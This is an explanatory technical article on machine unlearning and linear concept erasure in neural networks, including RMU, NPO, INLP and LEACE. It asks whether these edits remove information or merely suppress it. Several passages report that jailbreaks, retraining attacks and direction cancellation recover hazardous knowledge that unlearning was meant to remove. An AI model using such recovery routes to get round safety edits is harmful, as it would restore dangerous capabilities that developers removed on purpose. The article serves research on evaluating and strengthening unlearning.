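# Ablation, projection and localize-then-delete methods: do they remove information from a neural network or only hide it?

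## What it means to remove something from a neural network

Machine unlearning is the part of machine learning concerned with removing something from a model after training, such as one person's data, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. With large language models, researchers edit the existing model because the obvious alternative, training a new one without the unwanted material, costs far too much to do on request.

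Two edited models can be equally useless on a topic for different reasons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which further trains a finished model until questions about bioweapons or hacking disrupt its internal computation and it answers them with gibberish. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology could change only a reserved portion of the network, then set that portion to zero. Unlike RMU, this method doesn't train the model to respond to biology questions in any particular way. The response comes from the remaining parts of the network, which may or may not still contain knowledge of biology.

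### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between an input and its output, and they change with every input. The weights can store a fact that doesn't show up in the activations for the questions an investigator tried.

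Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons. A neuron computes a single value from a weighted sum of the numbers it reads, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that value, to the stream.

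Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, a unit vector r whose dot product with the residual stream measures how strongly the concept is present. They test whether a concept can be read from the activations by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the concept. They study what a neuron, head, direction or module contributes by ablating it, which means setting its contribution to zero or to a neutral value such as its average.

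### Removal, suppression and substitution

Removal is an edit after which nobody can recover the target information from the network. Suppression is an edit that stops the model from showing some knowledge or behaviour but leaves it recoverable. Substitution makes a model forget by training it towards a different output or internal state, such as a refusal, a wrong answer or noise. The term describes how an edit works, not how much information it leaves behind.

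*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. A model that never prints a person's address may still encode it, and a model retrained without a document may still produce similar content because it generalises from the rest of its training data. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested whether unlearning methods for image classifiers delete information or only suppress it. They identified internal features specific to the forgotten class and boosted them while the model ran. For most of the 12 methods they tried, the model regained much of its ability to recognise that class.

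Under the exact definition in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), a fact has been removed when the model's weights no longer depend on what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but nobody could work out from general knowledge whether the year was 1948 or 1949. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, the training documents recorded that year, and a developer trained a model on them and applied the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the edited weights in the two cases should differ only because training involves chance, and not in any way that depends on the year.

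Let Y be the correct answer, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. Deeb and Roger's condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so for every possible setting w of the weights, P(U(θ) = w | Y = 1948) must equal P(U(θ) = w | Y = 1949). With two equally likely answers it can be at most one bit.

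An edit can remove a fact from a network's output but leave it in the weights. Suppose that two weights, a and b, both equal +1 if the year is 1948 and −1 if it is 1949, and that the output depends only on a. Setting a to zero leaves the model with no preference between the years, whatever question it is asked. But anyone who inspects the edited weights, (0, b), can still read the year from b. The mutual information between the weights and the year is therefore still one bit, and it falls to zero only if b is also set to zero.

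If the condition holds, no probe, prompt or further training can do better than guessing, unless the tester supplies the answer. One successful recovery therefore refutes a claim of removal, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the claim, because another method may still work. For example, linear probes do poorly on RMU models, as Deeb and Roger note, but jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) still extract the material.

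The condition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, and nobody can compute it for a real model because that would take many training runs in both histories. Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They split a set of unrelated facts in two, retrain the edited model on one part and test it on the other. Since the first part doesn't help with the second, correct answers on the second must come from information already in the weights. This precaution matters because Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so a "recovered" answer may come from the test itself.

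### How RMU works

RMU starts from a finished model and two collections of text: forget data, on the hazardous topic, and retain data, on which performance should hold up. The researcher picks a layer, draws a random unit vector u once and keeps it fixed, and chooses a scale c. Further training then minimises

L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer of the model being trained, h₀(x) is the same activation in the original model, x_f is hazardous text to forget, and x_r is ordinary text to retain. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards the arbitrary point c·u. The second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two. When the model is asked a hazardous question, its later layers receive a vector unrelated to the question, and it outputs gibberish.

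RMU does well on its own benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* consists of four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25%. RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU is still a standard baseline. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during a model's initial training, used RMU as its comparison method for editing a model after training.

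RMU is nevertheless substitution, because its forget term trains the activations towards a chosen target, c·u. The term reaches zero when the activations equal c·u, which can happen while the facts remain intact in other layers. An earlier version of the method also trained the model towards a chosen target, though a more meaningful one. It shifted activations by the difference between those for "You are a novice at" some topic and those for "You are an expert at" it.

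RMU's inventors gave somewhat conflicting accounts of how deep its effect goes. Linear probes at every layer scored only slightly above chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Later evidence better supports the second account. Deeb and Roger's retraining attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tried, including RMU, and other researchers have restored some of the lost accuracy just by cancelling the direction that RMU adds.

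### Obfuscation, refusal and a quarrel over names

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, describe a model's knowledge as a graph in which a link such as "born in" joins a person to a place. They argue that many unlearning methods add misleading links and leave the true one intact. They call this obfuscation and regard it as adding knowledge rather than removing it.

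The main example, WHP+, trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. This hides the facts fairly well on open questions, but many of them reappear on five-option questions. The obfuscated model got 37% of these right, compared with 74% for the original Llama 3.1 8B model and 20% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, the obfuscated model took a cruder shortcut and answered yes to every question about the person, whether or not the claim was true.

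Sun and colleagues offer an alternative, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about the target. Accuracy on the five-option test fell to 19%. On open questions the model declined to answer 93% of the time, typically replying that it had no information. They treat this refusal as the sign of true unlearning because, they argue, a well-trained model responds that it doesn't know when it lacks an answer.

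A refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge, since models also refuse questions they could answer. DF-MCQ trains the model to spread probability evenly across the answer choices, so it is also a form of substitution. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate until refusals appeared, so they partly selected for refusal. When forced to answer yes or no, the DF-MCQ model said yes to 78% of the questions where yes was right and to between 58% and 66% of those where it was wrong. Yes was the right answer to only 23 questions, so that gap may mean little. Sun and colleagues see "no clear boundary" between obfuscation and unlearning.

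Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to undo the training. They include gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training objective on the data to be forgotten, and a gentler variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO). Suppression-intended methods are meant to control the model's output, even if the information stays in the network. Ren and colleagues include RMU in this group, along with trained refusals, training on wrong answers and, more surprisingly, locating the responsible neurons and pruning them.

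What a method is meant to do is a weak guide to what it does, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They know of no theory that guarantees gradient ascent removes information and no direct evidence that it does, and they collect much evidence that it only suppresses information. Similarly, classifying pruning as suppression does not establish how much information a given pruned network still holds.

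Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for edits that make a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They treat refusal as a kind of alignment, that is, of teaching a model to follow a policy. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) looks for a middle way in which the knowledge goes and the model also gives a coherent refusal when somebody asks for it. The labels in use conflict on almost every method:

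| Edit | Sun and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Early obfuscation | Removal-intended | Output suppression |
| RMU | – | Suppression-intended | Representation obfuscation |
| Training on false facts | Obfuscation | Suppression-intended | Knowledge editing |
| Refusal | Sign of true unlearning | Suppression-intended | Alignment |

### Three separate claims

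Someone who deletes part of a network, instead of training the model to respond differently, might claim any of three things for the result:

1. No replacement: nobody trained the model towards a substitute output or internal state.
2. Information gone: the edited weights carry no information about the target.
3. As if never learned: the model behaves like a data-filtered model, one trained from the start without the forget data.

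We can tell from the training procedure whether there was a replacement, but the other claims need experiments. An edit can involve no replacement and still leave the information where it was.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such a case on purpose. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and then applied NPO to make them forget 48 of these people. The NPO loss is

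L = −(2/β)·E[log σ(−β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)))]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to the answer y, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the taught city becomes less probable. No other city appears in it, so the model has no replacement to learn, although pushing one answer down does push others up, which may be why Sun and colleagues call NPO an early form of obfuscation. In some runs Kaleem froze the lower layers. The residual stream there remained identical, bit for bit, to that of the model before unlearning, so the facts were certainly still present.

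Kaleem compared these models with others that had never seen the 48 people. The comparison used AUROC, a score on which 0.5 means that a test cannot tell two models apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Tests of the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58, so anyone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the frozen models held no information about the 48 people. But linear probes on the last layer scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

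These models also fail the comparison with a data-filtered model when the tester checks probabilities and not just the top answer. A never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly one chance in 8,000. The two frozen GPT-2 models averaged −28, which is less than one in a trillion, and −46. Kaleem found that every unlearned model in the study made the correct city too improbable in this way. NPO also lowered the probabilities for people absent from every model's training data, so some of the effect was general damage, but not all of it. A model with no information about a person would have no basis for ranking that person's true city so far below the others.

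A real deletion can similarly leave information behind. In the method of Shilov and colleagues, biology articles that the labelling missed may update any part of the network, and any information stored outside the reserved portion remains when that portion is set to zero. A deletion can also remove too much. Setting every weight in a model to zero removes all the information without introducing a replacement, but the result is nothing like a data-filtered model, which still writes good English.

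If the edited weights had exactly the same probability distribution as the weights of a model retrained without the fact, they could not depend on an unguessable answer, so the fact would have been removed. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning this way and add that it is rarely attainable for large models. Researchers therefore compare the two models' behaviour, but similar behaviour does not imply that the edited weights are free of the fact.

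The comparison also depends on which data was left out of the reference model's training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between leaving out only the examples listed for removal and leaving out every example of the concept they illustrate. A model trained without 50 articles on viruses may still answer questions about them correctly, because it was trained on hundreds of others. An edited model that fails all those questions has lost more than those 50 articles contributed. If the aim was to remove virology altogether, the right reference is a model trained without any virology.

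Cutting out a component can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has, because the cut may leave the relevant words with extremely low probabilities. In experiments on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a correction to the model's output scores before measuring how much it had lost.

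## Erasing a concept with a linear projection

Linear concept erasure deletes a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a network's activations. It assumes the concept lies along one or a few directions and deletes them with a projection, a linear map P that gives the same result applied once or twice (P² = P). Researchers developed these methods mainly for fairness, so that a program sorting job applications by profession could not use the applicant's gender. The best methods have a proof of exactly what they delete, but the proof covers only linear probes.

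### From hundreds of projections to one

Early methods deleted directions that somebody had picked by hand, such as the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors, and call its weight vector w.
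2. Replace every vector x with x − (w·x / w·w)w. This deletes the component along w, so the classifier now gives the same output for every input.

A new classifier trained on the projected vectors can usually still predict the concept, because other directions carry part of it. INLP therefore repeats the two steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. On GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, a linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Ten rounds of INLP lowered its accuracy to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions lowered it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

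INLP's weakness is that it deletes many directions. To erase gender from biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer language model, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in succession, and each projection also deleted any other information along that classifier's direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even in conditions that favour the method. They assumed that the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates and that the concept's coordinates predict it perfectly. If the task coordinates also separate the classes among the few examples nearest the boundary, a margin-maximising classifier will still give them some weight, so its direction w tilts towards the task. The first projection then mixes concept and task features, later projections can't separate them,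 and enough rounds can reduce the vectors to zero.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found a more basic fault in INLP. It deletes the direction that best predicts the concept, which is generally not the direction whose removal most worsens prediction. In least-squares regression of a label y on a data matrix X, the best predictor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between data and label. After that single direction is removed, no linear regression can predict y better than a constant.

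Their own method, R-LACE, searches for the right direction by setting a classifier against a projection:

min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ))

The classifier's weights θ minimize the prediction loss ℓ, while the projection P, which can delete only k dimensions, maximizes it. The function g⁻¹ turns a score into a prediction. This game is hard to solve because the projections that delete exactly k dimensions don't form a convex set. R-LACE therefore also allows weighted averages of these projections, and alternates between small updates to θ and P. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats INLP as a sequential version of the same game.

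On the BERT biographies, deleting one direction with R-LACE cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. Deleting one direction with INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP reached a similar level to R-LACE after deleting about 100 directions, by which point accuracy at predicting the person's profession had dropped from 79.1% to 71.9%. After deleting one direction with R-LACE, profession accuracy was 78.9%.

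The same experiments included the usual alternative, training BERT against an adversary that predicts gender. The adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance during training, yet a new classifier trained afterwards predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The training had hidden gender from that one adversary without removing the information from BERT.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed Mean Projection, which does not require training a classifier. It averages the vectors in each class and removes the direction of the difference between the averages. This single projection worked about as well on gender as 35 rounds of INLP, but the paper did not prove that it always would.

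### When no linear probe beats a constant guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) supplied the proof in *LEACE*. They study linear guardedness, the condition in which no linear probe trained with a convex loss predicts a concept better than a constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

Let X be the activation vector and Z the label, written as a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

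- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class has the same mean: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.
- Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z: Σ_XZ = 0.

The step from equal means to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For any linear predictor η(x) = b + Ax and convex loss L,

E[L(η(X), Z)] = E_Z[ E[L(η(X), Z) | Z] ]

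≥ E_Z[ L(E[η(X) | Z], Z) ] (Jensen)

= E_Z[ L(b + A·E[X | Z], Z) ] (η is linear)

= E_Z[ L(b + A·E[X], Z) ] (the means are equal)

The last line is the loss of a predictor that returns b + A·E[X] for every input. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the converse, suppose a constant guess is already optimal under cross-entropy. Small changes to A then can't reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to A must be zero. For each class i, that derivative is a non-zero multiple of E[X | Z ≠ i] − E[X | Z = i], so the two means must be equal. The covariance Cov(X_m, Z_j) equals P(Z = j)·(E[X_m | Z = j] − E[X_m]), so it is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

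This result makes it possible to find the direction without training a classifier. For an edit of the form r(x) = Px + b, the covariance between the edited activations and the label is PΣ_XZ, so the edit guards the label exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Mean Projection works because it makes two class means equal. The condition determines which directions P must map to zero, but not where the edited vectors end up.

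### Whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses that freedom to move the activations as little as possible. Among all edits that satisfy the condition, it minimises the mean squared change E‖r(X) − X‖². The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

Here W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the activations and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ. The formula has three steps:

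1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by W, so that all coordinates have variance 1 and no correlation with one another.
2. Project: keep only the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the label.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁺ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract the result from x.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let X have mean zero and let the label Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, with

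Σ_XX = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Σ_XZ = (1, 0)

The class means are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only x₁ correlates with the label, but x₁ and x₂ correlate with each other. The whitening matrix is roughly [[0.789, −0.211], [−0.211, 0.789]], and it turns Σ_XZ into v = (0.789, −0.211). The part of a whitened vector that lies along v is (x₁ − x₂/2)·v. Unwhitening turns v back into (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0) from the original vector:

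(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The orthogonal projection sets x₁ to zero, giving (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is E[x₁²] = 2. Both edits erase the label for every linear probe, because x₂ has zero covariance with the label.

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, here x₁ = 0. LEACE also determines the line, in this case x₁ = x₂/2, and moves each point parallel to (1, 0) until it reaches that line. The projection is oblique because this movement isn't perpendicular to the line. In effect, LEACE replaces the deleted coordinate with the best linear estimate of it from x₂.

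INLP would delete both dimensions of this dataset in two rounds. A least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1), so the first round deletes that direction. The remaining combination, x₁ + 2x₂, still has a covariance of 1 with the label, so the second round deletes it too.

### Damage to other information

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured how much else each method destroys. They erased grammatical properties from BERT and tested how well it still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. For fine-grained parts of speech, with 45 classes, the results were:

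| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | – |
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean Projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

The standard BERT model's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 765 random ones leaves only three. BERT's collapse under INLP is therefore not evidence that it relies on parts of speech, but the drop under LEACE is. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 96.8% with LEACE and 92.2% with INLP, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other information.

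After LEACE, a probe for another property, grammatical dependencies, still had 14.3% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common class. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The class means are also estimated from a sample of text, so they may not match exactly on new text.

A harder problem is that the covariance with a label also reflects everything else correlated with that label. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if grammatical number were deleted perfectly, the choice of verb would reveal it unless the verb were deleted too. They therefore devised a measure that artificially breaks such correlations. By that measure, the single direction LEACE finds for the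 grammatical number of English verbs contains a large share of the information about number and little else.

The projection that moves representations the least isn't always the least harmful. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLICE, which adds a second constraint, PΣ_XY = Σ_XY, to preserve the representations' covariance with a label Y that the user wants to keep. They tested whether language models continue a sentence about a worker with "he" or "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's male stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE reduced that factor to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79.

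The aim was to keep factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The corresponding factor for factual gender was 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the effect it was meant to preserve. In Llama 3 8B, both methods weakened the effect, from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLICE. These edits were at the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

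### What happens when the next layer adapts

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same kind of biographies, encoded with BERT, using a linear classifier that predicts each person's profession. They measured bias by the gap in true positive rate between women and men. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses minus the same share for male nurses. They combined the gaps for all the professions by taking the root mean square.

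Erasing gender lowered profession accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier, a single layer, on the same erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

This is possible because LEACE equalises the average embeddings of men and women across the whole dataset, but not within each profession, such as nursing. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a probe can fail to predict gender across a whole dataset and still predict it among nurses. To counter this, they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

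When men and women are unevenly spread across professions, some difference of this kind has to remain. Suppose a dataset has 100 women, 30 of them nurses, and 100 men, 10 of them nurses. A linear "nurse score" that averaged 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender, would average 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men. Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average for both genders, so no such score can exist. Any linear score that separates nurses from the rest must therefore have different averages for men and women among the nurses, among the others, or both.

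The original classifier's weights suited the original embeddings. Refitting chooses the weights that best predict profession from what is left, and these can use the remaining differences within professions. This is a likely explanation, though Belrose and colleagues don't identify the clues the refitted classifier used. A test that keeps the rest of the network frozen can therefore overstate how much an erasure achieves, because it measures both the lost information and the old weights' failure to use what remains. Later layers can also offset a deletion without retraining, through a different mechanism called compensation.

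Refitting also removes LEACE's advantage over cruder projections. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions from either. In the two-dimensional example, (x₂/2, x₂) and (0, x₂) both contain only x₂, so a new classifier can extract the same information from each. The choice of projection still affects a frozen layer. For example, a layer that uses only the first coordinate receives x₂/2 from LEACE but a constant zero from the orthogonal projection.

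### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again from other information. The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of BERT, erasing negation with LEACE at layer 6 cut accuracy on a logical inference test from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers improved accuracy.

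Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. The erasers have to be fitted in order because changing the activations at one layer changes the means and covariances at all later layers, so erasers computed from the unedited model would delete the wrong directions. The procedure fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the erased activations through the next layer, and fits the next eraser to the output. INLP isn't suitable because its damage would build up from layer to layer until the model produced gibberish.

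An oblique projection can lengthen a vector. The map in the two-dimensional example sends (0, 1) to the longer vector (0.5, 1). In some models, such growth over many layers made the activations diverge. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection where necessary. The blend still erases the concept, because if two matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so does any weighted average of them.

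They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). For comparison, they deleted random directions and also scrubbed with SAL, an orthogonal projection that deletes the label's covariance directions. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

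| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B multiplied its loss by 2.5, while deleting random directions made no measurable difference. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that using SAL alone would have overstated this reliance.

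The Pythia results suggest that LEACE exaggerates it too. Both scrubbed Pythia models predicted text worse than the frequency table, which contains no grammar. A model that lacked only part of speech should at least match that table, so the scrubbing must have damaged something else or pushed the activations into a range that the later layers can't handle. Either way, the scrubbed models don't resemble a model that never learned the concept. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts.

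Scrubbing has been more informative in small models built for the purpose. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to translate sentences and to turn them into logical formulas, and isolated a part of it that handled unfamiliar sentence structures well. Scrubbing syntax from this part cut its accuracy almost to zero in every case except one. The exception was translation after scrubbing the grammatical links between words, where it still got some sentences right. They concluded that it relied partly on a method that doesn't use syntax.

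### No replacement, but the weights remain

LEACE satisfies the first of the three claims, that nobody trained in a replacement. It computes the eraser from the mean of the activations, their covariance matrix and their covariance with the label. It doesn't specify what the model should output or change the network's weights. LEACE does put a value where the concept was, such as x₂/2 in the example, but it estimates that value from the remaining data. RMU, by contrast, trains activations towards an arbitrary point that its designers chose.

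The second claim, that the information is gone, is false for the network as a whole. LEACE edits activations while the model runs, so the weights that compute the concept stay in place, and anyone who has the model can switch the eraser off. *LIBERTy* (2026), which calls LEACE the state-of-the-art erasure method, runs a model with and without the eraser and treats the difference in predictions as the effect of the concept. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the edit leaves the mutual information between the weights and a fact unchanged. The directions that carried the concept can also be recovered from the eraser, because they are the ones that P sends to zero.

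LEACE was also designed to erase properties of the input, such as the gender of a person in a biography, which the model gets from the text. The year in which the World Health Organization was founded has to come from the weights. Erasing a property of the input from the activations doesn't delete a fact stored in the weights.

A developer can make the edit permanent by building it into the next layer. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, then A(Px) = (AP)x, so the developer can replace A with AP and ship a model that has no separate eraser to switch off. But this changes only that layer. The earlier layers still compute the concept and write it to the residual stream, where any later layer that the developer hasn't edited can read it.

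## What information a linear projection leaves behind

In a dataset of four points in a plane, class A contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have their mean at the origin, so neither coordinate covaries with the label, and LEACE returns the points unchanged. A logistic probe turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability. Its best weights here are zero, so it cannot distinguish the classes.

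Two neurons are enough to tell the classes apart. Suppose each neuron applies the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|

This sum equals 2 for both points in class A and 0 for both points in class B.

Even a linear rule can beat guessing here. The rule "answer A if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" gets three of the four points right, missing only (−1, −1). This is consistent with the LEACE theorem because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A logistic probe with the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 gets the same three points right but assigns high probability to the wrong answer on the fourth. Its average cross-entropy is 0.997, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

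### From one layer to the next

The next layer of a transformer contains neurons much like these two. If both write the same vector v to the residual stream, the stream gains 2v for class A and nothing for class B. A linear probe after that layer can then identify the class perfectly, although a linear probe before the layer could get no information about it. Concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at the input of every layer, would delete this new signal before the following layer, but other neurons may already have combined the class with something else that LEACE does not remove.

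A classifier built from linear scores can also leak the concept. As *LEACE* notes, Ravfogel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the output probabilities of a multiclass classifier can reveal an erased concept to a second classifier that takes them as input. For example, suppose a three-class classifier gives each of the four points the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and 1. For a point in class A, one of the first two scores is 2, so the classifier picks the first or second class. For a point in class B, both are 0, so it picks the third. The choice reveals whether the point came from A or B because picking the largest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear.

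Belrose and colleagues restricted themselves to linear erasure because researchers often find that networks encode features in linear subspaces, so nonlinear methods may be unnecessary in practice. They were less sure this would hold for networks trained with an eraser already in place, which might learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear form.

### Recoverable or used

A successful probe shows that the concept is recoverable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the activations carry no information about a concept, though, the model's output can't depend on it through them. So if every probe in a family fails, that rules out use only if the family can compute everything the rest of the model can, and linear probes can compute far less.

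Probe accuracy may also be a poor guide to where a model uses a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still predicted missing words. Erasure made little difference before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, whereas linear probes identify part of speech best at earlier layers.

The probe results that follow show only whether a signal can be recovered after linear erasure, because they come from stored vectors and the rest of the original model wasn't run. To show that a model uses the surviving signal, an experimenter would have to apply the eraser, change only that signal and run the rest of the model. If the output changes more than it does after a random edit of the same size, the model is using the signal.

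### How much nonlinear probes recover

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more layers of neurons between its input and its output. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports how well such probes perform after several kinds of erasure. Its experiments used vectors compressed to 128 dimensions, taken from an image model for the bird photographs and from BERT for the other data. In the table below, a score of 0 means chance performance and 100 means perfect prediction. A linear probe scored below 10 after each erasure.

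| Data | Erased concept | Unedited | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of birds | Land or water background | 79.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Gender | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Tweets | Dialect | 56.0 | 53.0 | 55.1 |
| Online comments | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 42.8 | 31.4 | 36.0 |

A score of 98.1 on the biographies corresponds to 99% accuracy, averaged over men and women. Predicting gender from each person's true profession would score only about 76 on the test data, so the probe can't have relied on profession alone. LEACE therefore left almost all the information about gender in place, in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

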